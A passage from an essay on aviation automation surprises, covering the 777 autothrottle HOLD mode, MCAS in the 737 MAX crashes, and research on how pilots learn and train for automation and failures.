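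AIN (2014) reported that Asiana blamed inconsistencies in the automation's logic and said that the low-speed alert came too late for a recovery. Boeing disputed that the automation had contributed to the accident. maui defends Boeing, arguing that the aircraft did nothing undocumented and that the crew could have avoided the accident by following their procedures, including switching the flight directors properly. That defence holds for the note about FLCH but not for the flight directors, whose effect on the speed was in neither manual.

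Better documentation might not have saved this crew. Cox points out that 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and the instructor adding thrust, on a sunny day with the runway in full view. A pilot can notice that thrust is missing without knowing why. But Rosenkrans quotes the NTSB's William Bramble as saying that the crew gave the speed less attention because they expected the autothrottle to control it. An omission in a manual can leave pilots with that false expectation, and so weaken their monitoring well before they need the manual to diagnose a problem.

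Here is what an entry for HOLD could look like, put together from the investigators' accounts:

| Question | Answer for HOLD |
|---|---|
| What engages it? | The pilot overrides the thrust levers in FLCH SPD. It can also come on during a descent in VNAV SPD |
| What ends it? | The pilot selects the autothrottle's speed mode, or the autopilot and both flight directors are off at the same time |
| What does it depend on? | It depends on the pilot, because the levers stay where he leaves them |
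| What does the aircraft stop doing? | The autothrottle no longer controls the speed and will not wake up if the speed gets too low |
| How does the aircraft display it? | HOLD appears in green on the display in front of each pilot |
| How does trouble look? | The levers stay still while the speed falls through the selected value |
| How does the pilot leave it? | He sets the thrust by hand, then selects the speed mode |

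In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require better 777 documentation and courses, and a simulator demonstration of the cases in which the autothrottle gives no protection. It also asked for an expert panel to find out which methods of teaching automation work best. According to the forum thread *Emirates B777 gear collapse @ DXB?*, the NTSB wanted Boeing to add a specific statement about the flight directors to the manual.

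Boeing may since have improved the wording. In *777 FLCH getting stall protection*, a pilot who posts as punkalouver (2019) copied out a version of the notes that says plainly that the autothrottle gives no stall protection in HOLD, which is the word the pilot can see. The same post describes newer aircraft in the fleet on which the autothrottle leaves HOLD and adds thrust when the speed gets low. If this is right, pilots who move between older and newer 777s need both versions of the notes and need to know which aircraft they are flying.

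### MCAS and the assumptions behind it

Pilots of the 777 at least had a note they could find, but those flying the Boeing 737 MAX had no description of the function that contributed to two crashes.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in reshaped housings. When the wing met the oncoming air at a high angle, called a high angle of attack, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose further up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabilizer so they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

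The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out how the original version worked. MCAS became active when three things were true:

- A pilot was flying by hand, with the autopilot off.
- The flaps were fully retracted.
- The angle of attack, as measured by one sensor, was above a threshold that varied with the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.

MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, and moved it back once the angle fell below the threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. With a sensor stuck at a high value, this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

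Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's agreement. The company regarded MCAS as an extension of an existing trim system, and expected it to work in the background where pilots would not normally encounter it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the differences from the earlier 737 small, because it had promised airlines that their 737 pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training. The technical argument holds only while the sensor works, because a false reading could activate MCAS during an ordinary climb after take-off.

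Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating rested on assumptions about the pilots, which Boeing used for all its models and which agreed with FAA guidance:

- They would readily recognize the movement and could counter it with the normal flight controls, without a special procedure.
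- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration.
- They would follow the memory items, the emergency actions they had learned by heart.

The FAA's guidance used the word "immediate" and assumed that the forces would not last for any significant time. A later investigation by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

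Boeing's simulator tests also left out most of what a real crew would face. The testers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, and watched how pilots responded. They did not simulate the cause, a false angle-of-attack reading, which also sets off the stick shaker and warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. Pilots in the test had only one problem to deal with and could see what it was. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered the effect of several alerts at once.

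### The two Lion Air flights

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker came on as the nose lifted and stayed on for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and the cycle repeated several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then disconnected the electric trim motor with its two cutout switches. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and left it off. The crew flew to their destination, trimming by hand.

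The crew on this flight found the right response even though nobody on board had read about MCAS, which supports Boeing's view that the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer was enough. But they found it only after several repetitions and a small experiment.

After landing, the captain told an engineer that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for the control forces had come on. The NTSB's account of that conversation does not include the stabilizer. Without a description of MCAS, the pilots had no way to connect these complaints.

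The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610 with a different crew. The stick shaker came on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down after the flaps were retracted. The pilots trimmed against it, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes and retracted them again. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push except the last few, which they countered only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

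Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its final report of October 2019. One was the lack of guidance on MCAS in the manuals and training, which made it harder for crews to respond properly. The others included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, a design that relied on a single sensor, a miscalibrated replacement sensor, and the previous crew's incomplete log entry. The committee also criticized how the accident crew worked together. It treated missing documentation as one factor among many, as the NTSB had done with Asiana.

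### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302: a test of the bulletin

Before the second crash, Boeing issued a bulletin to pilots on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. According to the NTSB's summary, the directive described what a false angle of attack reading could do, including repeated nose-down trim and growing forces on the control column. It instructed pilots to carry out the existing runaway stabilizer procedure, set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

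The text also mentioned that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting the trim out, but it did not require this step. Neither the bulletin nor the directive named MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines in a separate message a few days later. Of the seven questions, the directive covered what the failure looks like and how to get out of it, but it did not explain that MCAS works only with the flaps retracted.

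Soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees more than the right one. The stick shaker came on, and the left and right instruments showed different values. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds.

| What the directive called for | What the crew did |
|---|---|
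| Recognize the failure and carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure | They discussed the cutout switches after the second nose-down push |
| Relieve the force on the column with electric trim first (optional) | The captain partly countered the first push and fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down |
| Set the switches to CUTOUT | The flight data are consistent with the crew having done so |
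| Trim by hand from then on | The first officer tried and told the captain that it was not working |
| Leave the switches in CUTOUT | About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again |

With the motor cut out and the nose still trimmed down, the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and high speed makes the stabilizer hand wheel very hard to turn. When the electric trim came back, the crew made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people aboard.

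The crew reached the right switches after fewer pushes than the crew of the first Lion Air flight. The directive may have helped, although the first crash had also been worldwide news. The crew had trouble with the steps after recognition, where the order of actions and the effort they take matter more than knowing the name of the fault. A simulator can show a pilot that the wheel may be too stiff to turn if he cuts out the motor too early, which a sentence about what "can" be done hardly conveys.

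Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributes the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS and faults the information and training Boeing provided. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but maintained that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. The NTSB wanted the Ethiopian report to cover the crew's use of trim and failure to reduce thrust. The French investigators, the BEA, also thought the report said too little about the crew. The NTSB's own 2019 report doesn't settle the matter, because it examines Boeing's assumptions and, as the NTSB noted on its release, does not analyse the pilots' actions.

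The disagreement is partly about what counts as adequate documentation. The directive is probably adequate if a written procedure only has to save a crew that follows every step. If it has to work for ordinary crews who have never practised it and must carry it out while the stick shaker is active, flight 302 is strong evidence that the directive is inadequate.

The FAA in effect adopted the stricter standard when it allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and push the nose down only once for each high reading. Pilots still had to complete ground training and a session in a full flight simulator before they could fly the aircraft. The session included a runaway stabilizer, trimming by hand, and a false angle of attack reading during take-off that made the speed readings unreliable and set off the alerts that Boeing's tests had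 left out.

### The case for telling operators less

There is a reasonable case against putting everything in the manual. Every added fact takes attention from the others, and pilots forget facts they never use. The Asiana trainee had apparently heard the relevant warning in class and still did not apply it. Explanations are also of little use to someone who is already overloaded. The NTSB cites research in which competing alerts narrowed people's attention and delayed their responses. On this view, a pilot with a runaway stabilizer should use the cutout switches whatever the cause, and explaining MCAS to him would only slow him down.

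Some facts are worth the space in a manual or bulletin because they change what the operator does. Boeing expected pilots to recognize a continuous nose-down movement of the stabilizer as a runaway. MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds, stopped, and began again five seconds after the pilot had trimmed. A pilot who is waiting for a continuous movement may not recognize one with pauses, so a description of this symptom belongs with the procedure.

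Pilots also needed to know that MCAS worked only with the flaps fully retracted. The crew of flight 610 had the flaps extended for almost two minutes. If they had known about this condition, they would have had a reason to leave the flaps extended, though they might not have thought of it with the stick shaker going. They had no use for the threshold at which MCAS switched on or the history of the engine housings. The smallest adequate operator model, described earlier, offers a way to separate the facts operators need from those they don't.

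Instructors, maintenance engineers and simulator programmers also read manuals, and they have time to think, so the overload argument, which is about a pilot in the middle of an emergency, does not apply to them. Asiana's ground instructor saw the autothrottle stop controlling the speed three times without finding out why. A clear manual entry would have let him teach the behaviour as a normal part of the design. The airline can put the action on a short checklist and the explanation in the manual, so that pilots in an emergency do not have to read through the explanation to find the action.

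### Manuals and tutorials for driving automation

Airlines can require their pilots to study and can test them afterwards, but carmakers can do neither with their customers, so researchers have tried other ways of delivering the same information. *User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster et al., 2019) compared an owner's manual with an interactive tutorial. Twenty-four people prepared with one of these or with a generic description of the system, then used the automation in a driving simulator. Those who had the manual or the tutorial understood the system better and operated it better than those who had the generic description.

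The experiment had only about eight people in each group, so it could show only large differences and is weak evidence on whether a tutorial beats a manual. The experimenters also made sure that participants prepared, and the participants drove soon afterward, whereas an owner who never reads the manual gets none of the benefit. Specific information helped in both formats, which is some reason to get the content of an entry right before spending money on how to present it.

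## Teaching how the automation works

The Asiana trainee had probably heard in class that the autothrottle would not always wake up, yet he expected it to protect his speed. To use such a fact in flight, a pilot has to connect it with what the aircraft is doing at that moment. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested whether airline pilots could make such connections in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They described five events in which the automation worked as designed but surprised the crew, and asked pilots to explain the aircraft's behavior.

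### What airline pilots could explain

Altogether 202 pilots filled in the questionnaire, and 178 of the replies were usable. Every pilot explained the take-off event in the table below and two of the other four. The last column gives the share of pilots whose explanations of the event were all acceptable.

| What happened | Why | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft turned sharply towards the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline and flew through it | The angle was too sharp, or the aircraft too fast or too close, for the turn the autopilot could make | 83.1% |
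| As the aircraft began to level off, the pilot selected a lower altitude, and the aircraft kept climbing | The autopilot had entered its capture mode and did not respond to the new altitude | 49.4% |
| Just after take-off the pilot selected a turn away from a hill, and the aircraft flew straight on | The autopilot keeps to the runway's direction until the aircraft reaches a certain altitude | 48.3% |
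| The pilot correctly entered a change of runway, and the aircraft did not join the new approach | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29.2% |
| The pilot correctly programmed a descent, and the aircraft missed the required altitudes | The aircraft's position, height and speed did not allow it to meet them, and the pilot could not see the calculation | 21.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are the numbers of pilots behind two of these percentages.)

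The marking was lenient. An answer counted if it named an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not say how that cause produced the behaviour.

Pilots did well on the missed beam because they could reason from their own flying. A pilot flying by hand will also overshoot the beam if they approach it too fast and at too sharp an angle. Nothing in manual flying corresponds to the take-off and capture events, so the pilot has to remember a rule in the software. In most aircraft, no display shows the altitude at which the autopilot can start turning.

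For the runway change and the descent, the pilot also has to know how the flight management computer stores and uses its data. Approaches usually start from a particular runway in the computer's database, so a new runway can break the connection between the route and the approach. If that happens, the aircraft continues on its last heading. If the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, the route stays connected and the same entry works. A pilot could make runway changes for years without learning why only some of them break the connection.

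That may be one reason experience made no measurable difference. The pilots had between 205 and 20,500 flying hours, but neither their hours nor their rank predicted how well they explained the events. Nor did their time in automated aircraft or the source of their automation training. Only eight pilots described their knowledge of automation as small or very small.

The survey was a paper exercise, and its events did not always apply to the aircraft the pilot was flying at the time. Some pilots who could not explain an event might still have recovered from it, perhaps by switching off the autopilot. The survey is therefore good evidence that many qualified pilots cannot accurately explain how the automation works, but weaker evidence about how they would fly.

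### Four facts about each mode

Mauro and colleagues blame training that teaches pilots to carry out a limited set of procedures and to stay within them. They don't want pilots to learn the engineering. For each mode, they want pilots to know:

- what the mode controls, such as the angle of the nose or the thrust
- which data it uses about the aircraft's current state, and from which sensor
- which targets it pursues, and where it gets them
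- what it does when it reaches a target or fails to reach it

The crew of flight 1951 knew that an altimeter had failed, but nobody had taught them which altimeter the autothrottle used.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015), contains the same four facts and gives some idea of how much it could help pilots to know the automation better. Trippe and Mauro analysed 234 reports of surprises that US airline crews had sent to a national safety database in 2012, and identified what set off the surprise in 213 of them. In 140 of these (66%), the crew had made an error in operating the automation, and about half of those crews were trying to comply with an air traffic control instruction. The automation or some other aircraft system set off 24% of the surprises. Training therefore has to cover the effects of both pilots' own inputs and failed equipment.

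Crews used some form of automation to recover in 110 of the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could compare the automation before and after the surprise. Pilots who know what each mode depends on have a better chance of choosing one that still works. (These are reports that crews chose to write, so the proportions may not hold for surprises in general.)

Operators who understand the modes perfectly can still be surprised. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* distinguishes an inadequate mental model from a failure to find, notice or interpret current information. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* said they knew that DR meant dead reckoning, but they did not notice it on the receiver. More lessons on dead reckoning would have helped little unless they also got the officers to check the receiver.

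### When knowledge of the mechanism helps

Most people make telephone calls without any idea of how the network connects them. So it is reasonable to ask why an operator should learn how a machine works when a list of steps is shorter. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, argue that such knowledge helps only if the operator can use it to work out what to do. They tested this with a device simple enough to teach completely. (The journal version of the work appeared in 1984.)

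The device was a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four lights, and the task was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people each learned ten procedures for it, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned that the panel fired a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. Energy flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and the knob connected one accumulator or the other to the weapon. One light came on when the booster was working, and another when the main accumulator was working. The training in the procedures themselves was identical for both groups.

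The story was fictional, but people could reason with it. For a failed booster, the taught procedure was to switch on the power, select an accumulator, press its button, see that nothing flashed, report a fault and shut down. Someone who knows that all the energy passes through the booster can tell from its unlit indicator that nothing further along will work, and can report the fault at once. Kieras and Bovair made some procedures inefficient to see who would find such shortcuts.

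| Measure | Learned the mechanism first | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn one procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures one week later | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken one week later, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Learning the mechanism took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. The first group therefore trained for about six minutes longer overall but performed better afterwards.

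Knowing the mechanism also led some people to conclude wrongly that the device could not work, so they never pressed the firing button. This mistake made up 28% of errors in the group that knew the mechanism, but only 5% in the rote group. An operator who reasons from a model can rule out something that would have worked, so an instructor should also teach trainees to test their conclusions when the test is easy and safe.

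The model did not help with every fault either. When the weapon itself had failed, the main accumulator's light was on and nothing flashed, so a person could work out that the other accumulator would not help. About 90% of the rote group and 80% of the model group tried it anyway. They had apparently reduced the malfunction procedures to one general rule of trying the other accumulator before giving up.

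In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked people to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those who knew the mechanism mostly deduced the steps and needed almost the minimum time. The others found similar procedures by trial and error, with much more effort. Kieras's follow-up report, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, adds that people were helped by information from which they could infer the exact steps, and that information about the device's overall function and general principles was not important. By that standard, telling a pilot that a particular mode needs a particular altimeter is more useful than a lecture on the principles of automatic flight.

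The experiments make a good case that operators can use their knowledge of how a device works to figure out procedures. But none of the panel's malfunctions involved a false light, so the experiments do not show that operators can do this when an instrument gives a false reading, as one did on flight 1951. An airliner is also far more complicated than this panel.

### A tutor for the mode display

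Before trainees can diagnose a failure, they have to know what the automation does when it works. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes a web-based program that teaches this for one airliner's autopilot. The program shows a working copy of the control panel and the main flight display. Pilots use it to practise telling from the displays what the autopilot is set to do, and choosing the control that will make it do what they want.

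The program's designers started from the autopilot's software. They described each thing the autopilot could do as a combination of five settings: its targets for altitude, speed and vertical speed, and its methods of controlling the nose and the thrust. Several combinations share the same mode annunciation. When the display shows THRUST and V/S, for example, the aircraft may be climbing towards the selected altitude, where it will level off, or flying away from it without a set altitude to stop at. Turning the vertical speed wheel can also have two effects. It can adjust the climb or cancel the level-off, which is what happened to the MD-88 crew.

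In the tutor, extra labels show what each control will do at that moment, and a message states the autopilot's current goal in words. The display also marks the region where the aircraft will begin to level off. The tutor gradually removes these aids until the trainee has only what a real cockpit provides.

One drill begins with the aircraft flying level at 5,000 feet and 250 knots. Air traffic control tells the pilot to climb to 6,000 feet. The trainee has to choose the right action, predict the new mode annunciation and name the autopilot's new goal. The correct action is to dial in 6,000 and pull the altitude knob. One of the wrong answers is to dial in 6,000 without pulling the knob. The trainee then performs the action and checks whether the annunciation and the goal change as predicted. The tutor corrects any mistake immediately.

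Because the tutor's lessons come from the actual software, they should be accurate even in rare situations that a manual's author might overlook. But they apply only to that software, and the 737 investigation found certified versions of the same autothrottle that behaved differently. The tutor also mostly teaches what the autopilot controls and which targets it uses, and much less about sensors. The drills that Sherry and colleagues describe don't include failures.

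The planned experiment would compare pilots trained with the tutor against pilots trained with the usual manuals, testing whether each group could choose the right actions and predict the autopilot's behaviour. The paper reports no results, so it shows what such a tutor can contain but not whether it teaches better than a manual.

### Letting pilots look for the fault

The tutor corrects a mistake at once, whereas in exploratory training the trainee looks for the cause and the solution before anyone gives them to her. This is meant to help her understand the system better and so improve transfer, the use of what she learned in a situation she did not practise. However, she may search at random and learn little.

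van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, in *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, a paper published in 2024, compared three ways of teaching 45 Dutch pilots to deal with autopilot failures. All the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments, but none had the additional qualification needed for a particular airliner or other complex type. They flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft with a modern autopilot at Delft University of Technology.

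Everyone had 15 minutes of classroom teaching, a short familiarization flight and two hours of training. In each part of the training, the pilots learned some autopilot modes and then met one or two failures that affected them. They flew each failure twice, and only the first attempt differed between the groups of 15:

- The solutions-first group learned beforehand what would fail and how to respond.
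- The unguided group had to find the fault and the solution alone.
- The guided group also had to find them, but received two scripted hints.

Before the second attempt, the instructor made sure everyone knew the solution. The two exploratory groups also had a general strategy: notice that the autopilot is behaving abnormally, identify the faulty sensor or system, work out how the fault affects the autopilot, and switch to another source of information or a simpler mode.

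### The blocked pitot tube

In one exercise, the pilots had to work out how a blocked pitot tube affects the displayed airspeed. An aircraft measures its airspeed by comparing the pressure of the oncoming air in this forward-facing tube with the pressure of the surrounding air at a static port. If something blocks the tube, the pressure trapped inside stays the same. The outside pressure falls as the aircraft climbs, so the displayed speed rises even if the real speed does not.

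The pilot had to climb from 5,000 to 6,500 feet in Flight Level Change, which controls airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, as on the 777. When the displayed speed is falsely high, the autopilot raises the nose to slow down. The real speed drops, but the displayed speed keeps increasing as the aircraft climbs. According to the instructor's script, this link between displayed speed and height is the telltale sign. *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (van Leeuwen, 2020) includes the full script for an earlier run of the experiment.

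In the guided group, the first hint came about 30 to 60 seconds after the failure and narrowed down the possible causes. The second came near the end of the attempt, or just after it, and narrowed down the solutions. The 2024 paper's examples seem to come from an exercise in which the main display failed. The instructor first asked whether the pilot could find out the aircraft's heading, and later whether he had looked at the other screen. For the pitot tube, an instructor might ask "What happens to the speed as we climb?" and then "Which modes can climb without using the speed?"

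To answer, the pilot needs to know what each mode depends on. For climbs and descents in this autopilot, the dependencies look like this:

| Mode | Blocked pitot tube | Blocked static port | Stuck elevator motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Level Change, which needs both pressures | Unusable | Unusable | Guidance only |
| Vertical Speed, Altitude Hold and altitude capture, which need the static pressure | Usable | Unusable | Guidance only |
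| Pitch Hold, which needs only the angle of the nose | Usable | Usable | Guidance only |

("Guidance only" means that the autopilot cannot move the elevator, but the pilot can fly by hand and follow the steering guidance on the display.)

The pilot should therefore switch to Vertical Speed, finish the climb and read the airspeed from the standby instrument. She has to watch the airspeed herself because Vertical Speed will hold the selected rate of climb even if the airspeed becomes unsafe. The exercise covered only the pitot tube, but a pilot who understands why Vertical Speed still works when that tube fails can also work out why it fails when the static port is blocked. Van Leeuwen and colleagues included a blocked static port among their test failures.

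### What guidance added

The test consisted of six flights, each with one failure. Two failures were the same as in training, and four were new. After each flight, the pilots had to say what had gone wrong.

| Group | Correct diagnoses | Median score on a ten-question written test |
|---|---|---|
| Guided exploration | 74.3% | 7 |
| Unguided exploration | 51.4% | 6 |
| Solutions first | 48.6% | 7 |

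The guided group did statistically significantly better at diagnosis than either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The written test showed no significant differences among the three groups, so an airline that used only a written test would have missed the advantage of guided training.

The unguided group also had the four-step strategy and the chance to explore, but it diagnosed no better than the group that got the solutions first. So the hints appear to have mattered more than the exploration. In the 2020 run, van Leeuwen had already found no significant difference on the main measures between exploration without hints and solutions first, with ten pilots in each group. The exploring pilots solved only 42% of the training failures by themselves, which van Leeuwen thought might have been too few for the training to transfer. A hint makes a pilot more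 likely to reach at least the right line of reasoning before seeing the answer.

Giving pilots the solution first may still help when exactly the same failure returns. In the 2020 run, one practised failure removed the airspeed and altitude readings, and the autopilot automatically switched to the best remaining mode. Six of the ten pilots who had explored switched away from that mode, compared with one of the ten who had received the solution. The comparison is small and partly anecdotal, but it fits the usual argument for procedures, that a pilot who already knows the answer should not have to rediscover it.

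Van Leeuwen and colleagues expected exploration to help more with unfamiliar failures than with practised ones, but found no sign of this in their 2024 experiment. The guided pilots made better diagnoses, but this advantage was not specific to either kind of failure.

### How far to trust the result

The 23-point lead over the unguided group is large, but each group had 15 pilots and the test came immediately after training. Nobody knows how much of the lead would remain after six months. The pilots were mostly middle-aged private flyers with little training in automation. Two hours of training had not made them proficient, and some confused the modes in the test before anything had failed. Airline pilots might gain less because they already know more, or more because the basic controls take them less effort.

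The diagnoses were also marked generously, because a pilot could name either the part that had failed or the function that no longer worked. The percentages correspond to scores out of seven, although the paper describes six test flights with one failure each.

The paper's speed results are harder to use. Pilots took an average of 124.5 and 121.2 seconds to find the best working mode in the two exploratory groups, and 152.1 seconds in the solutions-first group. The paper attributes both shorter times to the unguided group, but one must belong to the guided group. After statistical correction, only the unguided group was significantly faster than the solutions-first group. The times exclude failures for which the pilot never found the best mode, so a group could look fast while solving fewer problems.

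The paper is also inconsistent about how hard the training was. It reports no significant difference in mental effort during training in its results section, but says in its discussion that both exploratory groups found the training significantly more demanding. In the 2020 run, exploration did require significantly more effort. The inconsistency doesn't affect the diagnosis scores, but it makes it hard to tell whether guidance worked by keeping mental effort manageable.

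The task also differed from normal flying. The pilots had to keep using all the automation that still worked, because this showed whether they understood the failure. On a real flight, switching to manual control might be wiser. In training, each failure came right after a lesson on the modes it affected, so even the pilots who had to find it themselves knew a failure was coming and had a good idea of where to look.

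## Rehearsing failures the trainee cannot predict

The Delft pilots at least knew that something was going to fail. Most airline pilots also know this before their regular simulator checks, which follow standard scenarios. A pilot may know in advance that an engine will fail just after take-off, and have her response ready. In flight she would have to notice and identify the problem before responding, but if the instructor announces the failure, she practises only the response.

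Repeating an identical failure also keeps the trainee from learning which details matter. When the same engine fails at the same speed in the same wind every time, she can tie her response to any detail of the scene, because none of them changes. By the third run, she can repeat her last response instead of choosing one.

### The same emergency with and without warning

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about their study, all 18 responded correctly when an emergency came the way they had practised it. When the same emergencies came in situations that differed from the usual drill, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. Geven said this was because the drills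 never let pilots practise recognizing an emergency in its many forms.

These pilots clearly knew the procedures. But the researchers had changed the situations as well as the pilots' expectations, so some of the errors may have occurred because the situations were harder. Landman, Groen and colleagues used the same emergency twice in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). The emergency was a stall, in which the wing loses lift because the air meets it at too steep an angle.

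Twenty airline pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, had a briefing on stall recovery and practised eight recoveries from stalls and other unusual positions. Each pilot then faced a test stall twice, once knowing that the aircraft would stall when it passed a landmark and once without warning. Half had the warning the first time and half the second.

To disguise the unannounced stall, the researchers had told the pilots that the second part of the session would be about illusions of motion. They asked each pilot to start a climb at a landmark and pay attention to how it felt. Just before the landmark, they asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale displayed low beside the throttles. While he was looking at it, the simulator cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and trimmed the nose up.

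| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the autothrottle before using the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of these criteria when surprised, and nobody met more. They also took 4.1 seconds on average to make their first input, compared with 2.0 seconds when warned, though the sickness scale must account for part of the difference. Everyone recovered safely in both conditions, and the average altitude loss was less than 200 feet greater when they were surprised.

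The two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Casner's team did not report checking whether their pilots were surprised, whereas Landman's pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 without the warning and 1.4 with it. Many of Landman's pilots failed parts of the recovery even when warned, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would cope with surprise. Casner's pilots, however, had trouble even though they had performed their drills perfectly.

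(Surprise is not the same as startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, for which pilots can learn separate techniques.)

### Varied practice with engine and rudder failures

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a different way of practising would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. If one engine fails on such an aircraft, the other engine pulls the aircraft to one side and rolls it. The pilot counters this with the rudder and the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that control roll, but these need fast-moving air to work. Below about 80 knots, these controls could not hold the simulated aircraft straight against one engine at high power, so the pilot had to reduce power on that engine or gain speed, for example by descending more steeply.

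Every pilot practised this principle in 14 short runs, with about half an hour of flying in all. There were six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with a rudder failure and four with an engine failure. The two groups of ten differed in how the researchers arranged the runs:

- The predictable group repeated four runs, each three or four times, and finished one kind of failure before starting the next. They knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and that the following runs would be repetitions.
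- The varied group flew 14 different runs. The side of the failure, its timing and the wind changed, and the kind of failure changed after every two runs. Before the first run of each pair, the pilots knew only that something would fail. They learned what it was and what to do about it before the second.

The varied group was generally slower to identify the failures during practice. An instructor who judged the two methods by performance during practice would probably have preferred the predictable one.

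The test combined familiar failures in a new way. The pilots took off from a different airport. The right engine gradually fell to 40% power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots then had to land, which they had not practised with either failure.

| Result of the test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
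| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine as the speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final part flown with helpfully uneven power | 46% | 18% |

Three pilots from the predictable group added power when the ailerons stopped responding, which made the problem worse. Pilots in the varied group were better at handling the aircraft once it had become hard to control, and they found the events easier to understand and less surprising. They had no measurable advantage in naming the failures. They named the engine failure after 22 seconds on average, and the predictable group named it after 20.5, a difference that was not significant.

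### An unrelated failure

Before this test, both groups had flown another that did not involve uneven thrust. From lift-off, the displayed airspeed fell away from the true airspeed by one knot every second. A pilot could detect the error by comparing the reading with the angle of the nose, the climb rate, the ground speed or the feel of the controls.

The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only nine pilots in each group had usable times, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the difference was nothing like the gap in the landings, where the principle the varied group had practised applied. If varied practice had made the pilots better at handling surprises in general, they should have been clearly faster at identifying this fault too.

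The engine and rudder failures did not involve autopilot modes. The drifting airspeed is closer to what happened on flight 1951, because a sensor gave a false value and nothing flagged it. So an airline cannot assume that practising unpredictable engine failures will prepare its pilots for a false radio height. It has to vary the practice scenarios around the principle it wants them to use, such as which modes depend on which sensor.

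The experiment has other limits. The researchers changed the variety, order and advance information all at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The test also came soon after half an hour of practice. The pilots who had varied practice always knew that something would fail in the next run, so we can learn little from their success about the benefit of hiding the failure completely.

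### Practice with automation that fails

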